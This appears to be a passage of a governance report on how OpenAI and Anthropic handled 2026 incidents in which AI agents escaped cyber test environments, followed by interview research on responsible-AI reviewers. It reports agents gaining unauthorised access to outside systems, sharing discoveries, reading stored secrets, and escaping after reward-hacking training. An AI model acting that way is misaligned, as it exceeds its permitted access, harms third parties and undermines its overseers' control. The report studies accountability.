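On 27 June the responders investigated the alert and traced it to the message board. Their advice to continue is understandable up to a point, because the test was supposed to measure how well the agents could hack, and they could expect some suspicious network traffic. But the test was not supposed to let separate agents share their discoveries. The responders also seem to have missed that agents had gained administrator access the day before, since OpenAI says staff found the evidence only on 5 July. If they had known about that or about the internet access in May, they might have given different advice.

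OpenAI writes that the on-call staff "advised" that stopping was not required, but it does not identify whom they advised. Either the staff had the authority to stop the test and decided not to, or somebody else accepted their advice and was responsible for continuing.

The restart on 7 July is the most questionable decision. By then OpenAI knew that its internal service had been seriously compromised. Its staff had revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the routes they knew about and warned the service's developer of a flaw. These were sensible repairs, but agents were back on the internet early the next day. The leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board, although on-call staff had found it only eight days earlier. The information had not reached them from those staff, who also handled security incidents, or from the team that had noticed the problem in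 May.

Someone approved the restart, and OpenAI now says it needs to clarify who is responsible for certain decisions, including approving restarts. Requiring the approver to first ask every team whether it had seen anything related would have helped more than another technical check, because at least two groups already had part of the answer.

An alert sounded at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began to stop the tests at 17:37. It is normal to investigate an alert before shutting down expensive work, and the responders did not yet know of any connection with Hugging Face. But during those more than five hours, agents read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm. OpenAI shut down the remaining work using that family of models by 23 July, stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July, and found and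 shut down one more version on 29 July.

### Why the reorganisation is not the explanation

The dates don't support blaming the breach on OpenAI's latest team changes, and those changes can't explain why the May warning led to no action. The company moved its safety teams under a research executive in early July, after the May sighting and the June alert. Its Preparedness team still existed during the breach, even if the disputed report that it closed at the end of July is correct.

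The restart on 7 July came at about the time of the reorganisation, which could have affected the decision to restart by distracting managers or leaving them unsure whom to consult. However, no published account connects the two, and the same failure to share information had already occurred twice.

The gap existed even though OpenAI had a dedicated team for dangerous capabilities. One possible reason is that the team focused on models approaching release, while the main model in the breach was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Another is that nobody told the team. OpenAI has not published enough to show which applies.

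The incident is evidence that a separate safety team may not hear about every safety problem. Splitting up such a team could still do harm, because spreading specialists across more groups creates more places where a warning can get lost.

### Monitors that were not running

OpenAI had a tool, chain-of-thought monitoring, that might have made up for the missing reports. Software examines the reasoning a model writes while it works and the actions it takes, and flags signs of cheating or attempts to get round security. OpenAI says these monitors covered many of its most advanced training runs and most of its employees' use of coding agents, but they did not cover the tests that led to the breach.

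OpenAI says it had focused its monitoring more on employees' use of coding agents than on research work. It had also tested the models without some of the safeguards used in customers' versions, to measure everything the models could do. That is a good reason to remove a filter that would block hacking tasks during a hacking test. It doesn't justify leaving out a monitor, which can observe the models without affecting the result. OpenAI has not said who chose what the monitors would cover, or whether anyone considered these tests.

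OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may be optimistic, because the company improved the monitors used in its investigation after learning what to look for. Better detection would have helped, but people at OpenAI had already noticed part of the problem in May and could have given more than six weeks' warning.

### "Could" and "should"

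In its technical report, OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In its blog post, published the same day, it said they "should have". *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, points out the difference and treats it as important.

The difference between "could" and "should" matters for accountability. "Could" means only that an earlier response was possible, while "should" means that somebody at OpenAI failed to do something the company had reason to expect, which raises the question of who. OpenAI had not reconciled the two versions in either account, and neither account identifies a person or post with the duty to respond.

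Neither version contains an admission that an earlier response would have prevented the breach, although Constantin's headline makes that claim. There is some reason to doubt it, because OpenAI did respond on 5 July and agents found another way out soon after the tests resumed. An earlier response of the same kind might only have changed the date of the breach. To prevent it, OpenAI would probably have had to keep the tests stopped until it understood why the agents were cooperating, or correct the training that encouraged them to do so.

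### The plan to centralise incident response

In August, OpenAI said it would centralise and standardise the way it handles such incidents. It is adding a procedure for misbehaving models to its existing AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The procedure is meant to settle four matters:

- Which behaviour staff must escalate, and how urgently.
- How a report from an employee or an automated monitor reaches the right people.
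- Which safety and security teams must take part in the response.
- Who may pause work, isolate systems, arrange for affected outsiders to hear about it, and approve a restart.

These measures closely match the gaps in the timeline. A clear trigger for escalation could have helped the team in May, and rules about participation could have brought the June responders and the July leaders into the same discussion. In August, however, OpenAI still described some of the measures in the future tense. It promised to name the teams that must respond, but did not promise to publish who would hold each power.

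OpenAI has connected its monitors to a system that can page safety, security and research staff at any hour about the most severe alerts. If the staff cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. They can also end the experiment.

Under the new rule, work stops unless responders find enough reason to continue. This reverses the default that seems to have applied in June, when the test continued because responders did not find enough reason to stop it. The rule also gives on-call staff something close to the authority to stop work. If it had covered the alert on 19 July and staff had been paged immediately, they would have had to decide by 12:33 UTC, more than two hours before agents read the stored secrets.

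But the 30-minute limit applies only after a monitor has rated an alert as severe, so it would not have started when an employee noticed something strange in May. OpenAI still depends on a person to recognise such a problem, report it and find someone willing to act.

The board's Safety and Security Committee oversaw OpenAI's review of the incident, according to a spokesperson quoted in Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI also let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, and Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, investigate how the models had behaved. METR did not assess OpenAI's own investigation or its planned remedies, as Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*. The outside review therefore provides useful evidence about the models but little about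 whether the new procedure will work.

### Who tells the victim?

Partly because of the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reviewed its agents' other activity and found that one had also entered an Australian government website. On 18 June, while researching public medical spending, the agent got round restrictions on a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and reached files that were not public. The government and OpenAI both said they had found no evidence that it accessed patient records.

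OpenAI learned of this in August, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files In First Such Case*. On 10 September it notified Services Australia, which runs the portal, by emailing a public mailbox. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that the company took "way too long" and that the way it gave notice was "unacceptable". He raised the matter directly with Altman.

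Albanese's complaint covers two delays. OpenAI says it didn't know from June to August what its agent had done, which was a failure of monitoring. After finding out, it took between 10 and 40 days to tell the government, depending on the date in August when it learned. This was a failure to notify promptly, unless OpenAI needed the time to establish what had happened.

There may have been some reason for caution. OpenAI told Cyprus Mail, in *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), that it had identified activity involving several Australian government websites and services, and that its models "took actions we did not intend". A false or incomplete warning can cause confusion, but a company can send a short first notice and add details later. OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents' probable involvement on the day it found the evidence, although that was easier because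 the two companies were already comparing findings.

It is unclear who at OpenAI was responsible for notifying Australia. A security engineer may have found the access without knowing which agency to contact. A lawyer may have wanted firmer facts, and someone in government relations may have had the right telephone number but not known there was anything to report. Each could have had a good reason to wait, with nobody responsible for the total delay. One named person in charge could have set a deadline for the first notice and made sure a person received it. The notice was sent to a public mailbox, which suggests that nobody was in charge of it or that whoever was had no better contact.

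OpenAI's August plan included deciding who coordinates notices to affected parties. It published that plan 15 days before sending the email. Either the new arrangement was not yet working or it produced a result that the Australian government found unacceptable.

The same question arises for the Australian government. Services Australia took five days to report the email to the government's cyber security centre, and Albanese's office heard about it only on the weekend before he announced it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) cites emails and texts that show further delays within the government. The Australian investigation will also examine why government systems did not detect the agent. None of this excuses OpenAI's delay, but a good notification procedure also needs someone at the receiving organization whose job is to act on the notice.

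### Objections from OpenAI's own safety staff

An escalation rule does little good if employees are afraid to follow it. In October, KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety and alignment teams, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. They said OpenAI had used a pretext to punish them for speaking openly about safety or working with outside researchers, and that their dismissal had a chilling effect on former colleagues.

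OpenAI denied this. It said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it agreed with their recommendations and remained committed to outside evaluators. Balesni said he had never shared the company's intellectual property. An outsider can't settle the dispute without seeing the evidence behind the dismissals. Whoever is right, employees who are unsure what the policies allow may decide to say less, including to people inside OpenAI who need to know.

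After these dismissals, David Robinson resigned from OpenAI's Safety Systems team and criticised the company in an essay in *The Atlantic*. He had worked there for three and a half years, helped draft its Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major model launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, so he knew OpenAI's review process well, at least for releases.

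Robinson thinks the main problem is culture. In passages quoted by Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, he describes a company that begins with "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise, and hurries from one launch to the next without enough care. He wants AI companies to use safety expertise from other industries, and he wants new scientific methods for making sure, before anyone builds more capable models, that they will behave safely when nobody is watching.

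He draws a comparison with nuclear power and aviation, where engineers plan for machine failure and human error. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he cited the Hugging Face breach and a later incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent. The later incident shows that giving an engineer permission to halt a test accomplishes nothing if the mechanism she uses doesn't work.

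Robinson criticises OpenAI for its habit of releasing products and improving their safeguards afterwards. This fits the case only partly, because the main model was never meant for release. His broader point fits better. On 5 July OpenAI found a serious compromise, fixed the faults it could see and was running the tests again two days later, as one would expect from people confident that they can deal with the next problem when it comes. More caution might have led them to ask what else they didn't know.

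But culture alone is too vague an explanation to show who should have acted. A cautious employee in May would have needed to know where to send her concern, and a cautious responder in June would have needed the authority to stop the test. Robinson said he should ideally have stayed to fight for a change in thinking, but the pace of work made this nearly impossible. If someone who helped write the company's safety rules felt unable to change the pace, a junior engineer with an odd test result would probably have found it harder.

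OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. It also said it was expanding its work with outside evaluators and its real-time monitoring. OpenAI's pauses since August support part of this reply, but they do not resolve Robinson's complaint about fixing problems only after they appear, because the company began the pauses after the breach.

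### "Rogue" agents and the people who ran the tests

Nguyen and colleagues argue that describing the incident with words such as "rogue" and "misaligned" makes it sound as if the agents acted on their own intentions, when people at OpenAI had set their goals and decided how to contain them. They describe the breach as a conventional failure of technical and operational safeguards, for which a company can be held accountable. An investigator who starts by asking why the model behaved as it did may end up helping the company defend itself.

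They trace the failure over 64 days, from the internal team's sighting on 26 May to the shutdown of the last version on 29 July. Their account is harsher than OpenAI's in places. They say that OpenAI overrode the June alert, although responders investigated it before advising that the test could continue. They also count the delay up to 29 July, although OpenAI had begun stopping the test itself on 19 July. These differences do not justify the decisions to continue in June and restart in July. People made both decisions with at least some evidence of trouble in front of them.

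The argument is weaker if it means that investigators should pay little attention to the models. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and the agents used previously unknown software flaws. To prevent another breach, engineers need to understand why the agents cooperated and kept looking for answers outside their test. OpenAI attributes part of this to training that rewarded the wrong behaviour. People were involved in that too, because someone designed the training and someone was supposed to check what it rewarded. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had entered real systems during tests, which suggests that the technical problem does not arise only under OpenAI's managers.

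Two months before Nguyen and her co-authors published their article, OpenAI acknowledged that weaknesses in its response and escalation contributed to the breach. But it described the agents' conduct in much more detail than its employees' decisions. The list of key events at the end of its technical report gives many of the agents' actions to the minute but omits the internal team's sighting in May and the alert on 27 June, which appear only in the main text.

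OpenAI presents that list as a technical record and says it is still reviewing its processes. Investigators may not have to wait for that review to finish. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company and that other states have asked it to preserve internal documents. The most useful documents would be any records of the messages sent after the May sighting, the advice given on 27 June and the approval to restart on 7 July.

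## Anthropic: one named officer for the safety policy

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has put one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, in charge of its safety policy. Many teams do the work, and Anthropic writes in its public roadmap of safety goals that people in different departments will have to coordinate "across reporting lines" to meet many of them. Outsiders at least know which post to ask about at Anthropic, whereas they have to guess which body at Google accepts the most serious risks. The breaches that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 are a harder test of this design, because an officer can act only on problems that somebody notices and brings to him.

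### The officer's job

The current rules are in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. The officer is responsible for carrying out the policy and for seeing that the work has enough resources. He also has these duties:

- Approve "relevant" decisions to develop or deploy models, based on Anthropic's risk assessments.
- Check major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, against the policy.
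- Propose changes to the policy and decide what it means in doubtful cases.
- Receive and deal with reports that the company may have broken it.

One person therefore interprets the rules, applies them and helps rewrite them. Staff can get a consistent answer quickly, but if the officer misreads a rule, the mistake could affect all three duties.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took on the role in October 2024, when Anthropic was also hiring a head of responsible scaling to coordinate the work between teams. The current policy describes the post without naming its holder. Because the policy covers only catastrophic risks, such as threats to human existence, Kaplan's post does not make him responsible for the many other harms an AI model can cause, which Anthropic handles through its usage policy and separate research.

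### Two signatures

Approval centres on the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Specialists assess the company's models and draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the development and deployment plans that depend on it can go ahead. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that chooses most of the directors, have a part in some decisions:

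| Decision | Who makes it | What the board and the Trust do |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a Risk Report and the plans that follow from it | Chief executive and officer | Receive the decision, the report and the internal criticism afterwards |
| Go ahead largely because competitors' models already pose similar risks | Board and Trust, as well as the two executives | Both must approve the report |
| Choose an outside reviewer for a Risk Report | Anthropic | The board gives advice and the Trust must approve |
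| Change the policy | Chief executive and officer propose | The board approves after consulting the Trust |

The second row is stricter than Google's rule. Google also lets its assessors consider competitors' models, but its framework does not require them to refer the decision to a higher body when they do.

Anthropic can release a new model before the next Risk Report, but if the model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, the company must publish a separate analysis of its risks. The officer's general duty to approve relevant decisions presumably covers the release, although the policy does not list which decisions are relevant.

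The officer can probably block a release by withholding his approval, since the policy requires both executives to agree. But Anthropic does not explicitly give him the power to stop a release alone. The policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between him and Amodei, and does not require it to go to the board. On paper, he still has more power than OpenAI's advisory group, which only makes recommendations to the chief executive.

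The board and the Trust also get a better record than OpenAI promises its directors, because the internal criticism comes with the report and they can see objections that the two executives rejected. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. This review can help find errors, but it is hardly an independent check when the question is whether Claude itself is misaligned.

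### A founder checking founders

Kaplan is not independent of the people who want to release models. Mint's *Meet the five Anthropic co-founders* credits him with helping to develop constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training models to follow written principles, so he is judging the risks of research he helped create. He also held about 242 million shares on 30 September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reported a price of $99 per share soon after the company's stock market listing, which would make his shares worth about $24 billion. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that the founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which would still leave him with nearly $5 billion.

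Amodei's signature adds little independence, because he is also a founder and owns a stake of almost the same size. The seven founders together control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and each founder has one vote on how to cast them. Amodei's sister Daniela, another founder, chairs the board.

Giving the job to a founder has some advantages. A hired compliance officer may fear for her career if she tells the chief executive to wait. Kaplan would keep his shares if he did so, and his standing among the founders would make him hard to ignore. His shares also give him a reason to prevent a disaster that could ruin the company.

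The policy does not state who appoints or removes the officer. Presumably Amodei can do both, and the board could tell him to. Meta's privacy compliance officers have firmer protection, because Meta can't remove them without approval from its board's privacy committee.

The trustees are the most independent people in this structure. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* describes the Trust as five people with no financial interest in the company, who can elect and remove most of its directors. But the AI commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the share prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust, and thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not a safety body. The Trust usually learns of a Risk Report after the two founders have approved it.

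### Reporting a breach of the policy

Employees can report possible breaches of the policy anonymously or under their own names. They can go to the officer or to at least one executive who does not report to him. If the complaint is about the officer, they must be able to take it to at least one board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, keep a record of its findings and protect the employee from retaliation.

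The board gets a quarterly account of all reports, including those that investigators could not substantiate. It must hear promptly about any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk. In February 2026 the company added a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation, according to Anthropic (2026). This helps employees who have seen something odd but are not ready to accuse anybody.

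These are good rules for an employee who suspects a breach of the policy, but they are less useful to an engineer who notices that a test computer can reach the internet. She may treat it as a technical fault and fix it without thinking of the Responsible Scaling Policy.

Anthropic has sometimes found its own breaches. In its first compliance review, in 2024, it reported that it had finished a set of evaluations three days late and that some tests had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the risk minimal and extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. The change was defensible, since rushed tests can be poor, but when a company rewrites a rule after failing to meet it, someone other than the person responsible for the rule needs to check the reasons. Anthropic now commissions an outside review of its procedural compliance about once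 a year.

### The pledge that version 3.0 dropped

Before February 2026, Anthropic had committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 of the policy replaced this commitment with a set of measures Anthropic plans to take by itself and a stricter set that it recommends for the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" alone.

Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful company pauses and the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace of development, and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet but thinks it is likely enough to prepare for.

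Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has built or is about to build a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, which could happen if the delay is long enough. If competitors with such models all have strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until it matches them. Both promises depend on what Anthropic knows about other companies, and it admits that it will often know too little to tell whether they apply.

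Holden Karnofsky, who was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments, argued for the change because he thought specific commitments had been a mistake. thezvi makes the best-developed objection in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He accepts that withdrawing a promise can be right but says the company must still face consequences for breaking it. People had made decisions based on the old pledge, and governments and other laboratories now have less reason to trust any such promise. He also thanks Anthropic for announcing the change before it broke the rule in practice.

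The choice of officer matters more under version 3.0. The old policy specified, at least in principle, when the company had to stop, while the new one leaves the officer and Amodei, the chief executive, to judge whether an argument for safety is strong enough. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back, and version 3.0 relies mostly on their willingness.

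In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would start training its next generation of models in January, at least six weeks late, and move dozens of employees from model development to security and monitoring. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. The delay is good evidence that Anthropic can slow down without the old pledge, but it doesn't show that the officer can force a delay, because the published report describes no role for him in the decision.

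The officer's judgement also matters for the threshold at which a model counts as "highly capable". One way to meet the threshold is for AI's contribution to research to double the pace of AI progress. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's website.

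Outside reviewers had already questioned the earlier assessment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The public report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the private version. Reasonable people could disagree about a case this close, but the policy makes the officer responsible for interpreting it, so an investigator would at least know whom to ask for the reasons.

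### Breaches in somebody else's test environment

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity evaluations going back to April. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, explains that the tests ran in a third party's environment, where somebody had mistakenly left internet access open. Anthropic, like OpenAI, had removed cyber safeguards for the tests.

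The outside evaluator therefore seems to have been responsible for the configuration, although the August post does not name the firm or the person who should have checked it. Anthropic was responsible for relying on that configuration, and admits that it depended largely on this single layer of defence when it needed several.

Anthropic also maintains that its internal security did not contribute to the incidents. This is true in the narrow sense that the models did not break out of its own systems. But the company calls the incidents a failure of operational security and concedes that its security work had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". Anthropic's job included deciding how closely to watch a partner's tests.

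The open connection does not fully explain the incidents either. The models had been told that they had no internet access, and Anthropic thinks they may have explained away evidence that the systems they were attacking were real. It also found them willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Claude Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had intentionally allowed internet access. In an earlier letter to Congress, Anthropic had attributed its incidents to the misconfiguration and not to misaligned goals. The company later backed away from this claim, according to criticisms by Nathan Calvin reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

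At OpenAI, employees saw warnings before the Hugging Face breach but failed to pass them on. Anthropic describes no similar warning. It began looking in July because OpenAI had disclosed its own incident, which suggests nobody recognised the April breach for about three months. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but for most it reviewed only a sample of the transcripts afterwards.

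A sample can miss a rare event. Suppose, with invented figures, that an evaluator runs 1,000 tests, a model escapes in three of them, and Anthropic reviews a random 5%. The chance that the sample misses all three escapes is about 0.95³, or 86%. Naming an officer makes it clear whom to ask about the company's policy, but in this example the officer probably wouldn't have known about the escapes.

### What changed after the breaches

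Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly paused its own. It also stopped higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. It then asked every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to new practices:

- Run cyber tests without internet access by default, and verify the configuration before each evaluation.
- Have the model try to escape beforehand, under close human supervision.
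- State in every prompt which targets and actions are allowed.
- Monitor the test as it runs, and end it if the model goes outside those limits.

These measures address the known faults and give evaluators clearer duties. If a test needs internet access, Anthropic will work with the evaluator to decide whether they can reliably detect and halt a model that exceeds its limits. But the company does not identify who on its staff must confirm that a partner has followed the rules, or who gives permission to start.

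The transfer of 150 product engineers to security, the staffing change that attracted most attention, predated the disclosure, but ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presented it as part of the response. Anthropic had begun its security drive in early April, and most of the teams involved had met their targets by early summer. The transfer shows that the company was willing to put security ahead of new features, but it did not prevent the breaches or close the gap in evaluations.

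Anthropic had stricter approval rules for its training environments, the sets of tasks on which it trains models. In April it froze changes to them for about a month, found problems in more than 10%, and required every repaired environment to pass a new review before reuse. Each environment had an owner who was expected to test and fix it. But human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors as false alarms, and the faulty environments stayed in use.

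Those dismissals could have serious effects. When Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating, the model tried to break out of a simulated test and attack other simulated systems. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

For its own evaluations, Anthropic has built a monitor that blocks a suspected escape, ends the task and "alerts a human", so a test can stop before any manager has to decide. Anthropic does not specify who receives the alert or when that person must tell the Responsible Scaling Officer, a post the August account does not mention.

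## What responsible-AI staff told researchers

Company documents rarely explain how reviewers get product teams to make changes, but researchers have asked reviewers about this in anonymous interviews. Many had little authority over the products they examined and relied on personal contacts and tact to get changes made. A reviewer may lose those contacts when a company reorganises, though the interviews can't show how often this leads to harm.

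### Who took part

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed people who worked on AI ethics at technology and consulting firms. Rakova and colleagues had earlier spoken to people with similar duties, many of whom did the work alone or in their spare time. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (2022), Widder and Nafus interviewed engineers who build AI systems, whom reviewers usually have to persuade.

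| Study | Participants | How the researchers found them | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ali and colleagues | 25 people, four of them in machine learning jobs without an ethics role | Messages to more than 150 people, referrals, LinkedIn suggestions | Observation at talks and conferences in 2022; published June 2023 |
| Rakova and colleagues | 26 people at 19 organisations, 21 of them in the United States | Referrals | Late 2019 |
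| Widder and Nafus | 27 people from companies, universities and open-source projects on four continents | Public email addresses, existing contacts, referrals, paid services | First published September 2022 |

These samples are small and the participants chose to take part. At most one in six of the people Ali and colleagues contacted agreed to an interview, and many refused because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Staff at the most secretive companies are therefore probably missing, and people with a grievance may have been more willing to talk. The researchers also told participants they were interested in barriers and challenges, which probably led participants to mention more of them.

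The findings come mostly from people's accounts of their own work. None of the three studies compares the same products under a separate review team and then under embedded reviewers. A company would need that comparison before deciding whether to split up its team.

### Review by persuasion

Most of the reviewers Ali and colleagues interviewed found product teams friendly. Problems arose when a recommendation threatened a launch date. Senior executives set these dates, often to beat investors' expectations, and product managers decided whether there was time for a fairness test or money to relabel a dataset. One former engineer said that no vice president would defend the ethics team if it got in the way of a launch.

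Product teams often made this worse by asking for a review after they had trained the model, when even a modest change could force people to rush. Interviewees had better experiences when they joined during the design stage, which supports the main argument for embedding reviewers.

Responsible-AI staff lacked the authority to require changes, so they turned to persuasion. Dave (the researchers changed all the names) found out who had the most influence in a product team, then worked with its manager and an engineer to decide who should hear his results. Kate rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics", and told teams she was there to help them make a better product.

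This approach can work, but it distributes review badly. Reviewers tended to work closely with willing teams and sometimes gave up on indifferent ones, so how much review a product got depended partly on its team's attitude, when it should have depended on the product's risk. One director told the researchers that he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team and that ethical problems rarely came up in his part of the company. But academics had repeatedly criticised that part for racial bias in its algorithms.

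Some product managers may not know whom to ask. Ali and colleagues contacted ten managers at large technology companies through their own networks. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company. A reviewer can hardly rely on goodwill from managers who don't know her team exists, though six people are too few to support a general claim.

A minority of interviewees worked under firmer rules. Their companies required an impact assessment at the start of development, and a committee then had to approve any sensitive product. Most of these interviewees liked this arrangement. Reviewers could still use tact, but product teams could not avoid review by ignoring them.

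### Losing contacts in a reorganisation

Several people whom Ali and colleagues interviewed complained of frequent reorganisations of their own teams or the product teams they worked with. James, a doctoral student, gave the most detailed example. He had three bosses during a three-month internship and could not find people who knew the history of the work, so he risked repeating projects that colleagues had already tried.

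The researchers add that reorganisations could break the relationships reviewers depend on. One intern's experience is weak evidence for this, but the risk follows fairly directly from how the reviewers worked. Dave's method depends on knowing whose opinion matters in each team, and that knowledge goes out of date when those people move, even if his own job stays the same.

Three years earlier, Rakova and colleagues had found a similar dependence on contacts. Their interviewees relied on networks of trusted colleagues to spread information and settle disagreements, and several said managers listened to their concerns because of their own seniority. A junior reviewer who loses a senior ally in a reorganisation may therefore keep all her formal duties but find that nobody listens to her.

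Keeping a responsible-AI team together does not fully protect it from this, because a company can still reorganize the product teams around it. But dispersal probably adds a second loss, because a reviewer who joins one product group will get to know that group better but has less reason to keep up with the other seven.

### Judged by the product's numbers

People embedded in product teams told Rakova and colleagues that they often had to describe their work in standard product measures, such as clicks, new users or the rate at which customers leave. Volunteers, who did responsible-AI work outside their official jobs, struggled to fit it into their performance reviews at all. They made up 11 of the 26 interviewees.

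Suppose an embedded reviewer finds that a shopping app steers people with gambling problems towards prize draws. She persuades the team to remove the feature, and clicks fall by 2%. If her manager judges everyone by clicks, the removal counts against her, and the harm she prevented does not appear in any figure.

James faced an even harder standard of proof at a company that made its money from users' attention. His team looked for evidence that the platform was causing real-world harm, and the evidence had to be strong enough to show that slowing the spread of some material would cost less than leaving it alone. He never saw his team find any. Requiring evidence is reasonable, but a product will usually go ahead if reviewers have to prove a future loss and the product team doesn't have to prove safety.

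The evidence shows that companies rewarded product results, and that product managers controlled the time and resources reviewers needed. When a company disperses its reviewers, the same manager may also write their appraisals. These conditions strongly suggest that delaying a launch could harm a reviewer's career, though neither study documents a case in which someone missed a promotion for that reason.

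Interviewees felt at risk. Sam told Ali and colleagues that loudly calling for a product to slow down was risky because the process did not allow for it. Dave left a company whose AI ethics work he had started. He expected that if a serious problem came up near a launch, he would have to become the whistleblower, with no protection. He also thought companies left decisions about such problems to people who were often too junior to make them.

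Some staff faced more pressure than others. Ayesha, a Black woman who had worked at several technology companies, said that the colleagues most invested in the work often belonged to marginalised groups themselves. When nobody at a company has a clear duty to object, the people who feel most strongly about a harm may end up taking the risk of objecting on everyone else's behalf.

### Harm as the next team's problem

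The engineers Widder and Nafus interviewed generally accepted that AI could do harm but thought dealing with it was somebody else's job. The researchers attribute this partly to modularity, the practice of building software from separate parts so that an engineer can work on one without understanding the rest.

One engineer had assembled a demonstration translation system from existing components. He did not take full responsibility for the underlying framework, because other people had built it. He also thought that final responsibility for biased translations belonged to the client who deployed the system. Another engineer, who led a team making virtual-reality software for defence companies, was glad that programme managers dealt with customers and spared him certain "social aspects" of the work.

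These engineers often worked in different organisations from the people who would use their software, so the finding may not apply to teams within one company. But *No One to Blame* (2026), a paper on gaps in accountability for AI, also describes the problem of many hands inside single organisations. An embedded reviewer might come to share her colleagues' idea of where their responsibility ends, and leave it to someone else to review how the components work together.

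Some of the same interviews support putting reviewers close to the work. A team developing a body scanner tried it on themselves and talked frankly about how the results made them feel. An engineer on another project watched training footage of garment workers who worked from six in the morning until nine at night, and realised the system her client wanted would report a worker's rest as inactivity. A reviewer who saw only the client's description, "object tracking", could easily have missed this.

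In a later summary, *AI supply chains make it easy to disavow ethical accountability*, Widder (2023) suggests three remedies. Developers could keep modular software but specify who is responsible for each ethical task, strengthen the links between the people who make different parts, or look for ways of working that don't depend on modules. The first would require the least change at a company that has already dispersed its reviewers.

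### Objections that nobody writes down

The engineer who worried about the garment workers did not have to refuse the job, because her team gave it a low priority until the client went away. Widder and Nafus treat this as quiet resistance. It may have been her safest course, but it may have left no record of her objection.

Kate's tactful language creates a similar problem. If she presents reducing a discrimination risk as a way to improve the product, and the manager declines, the file may show only that he turned down a suggestion about quality. An investigator could then read the whole file without learning that Kate had warned the manager about discrimination.

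An ethics assessment can fall short if the wrong person fills it in. An engineer on a body-scanner project felt he would exceed his authority by answering some of the assessment's questions, which were about the wider product and business. At another company, a researcher who regularly talked to customers thought he could add useful knowledge to such assessments, but completing them was not his role, and software engineers usually did it.

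Decisions to stop work can be just as opaque. One engineer learned from an executive announcement that his company had cancelled two of his team's large contracts on ethical grounds. He agreed with the decision but wished staff could have taken part in it. Someone at the company clearly had the authority to stop work, but an engineer with a similar concern would not have known how to raise it with them.

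### What newer studies confirm and contradict

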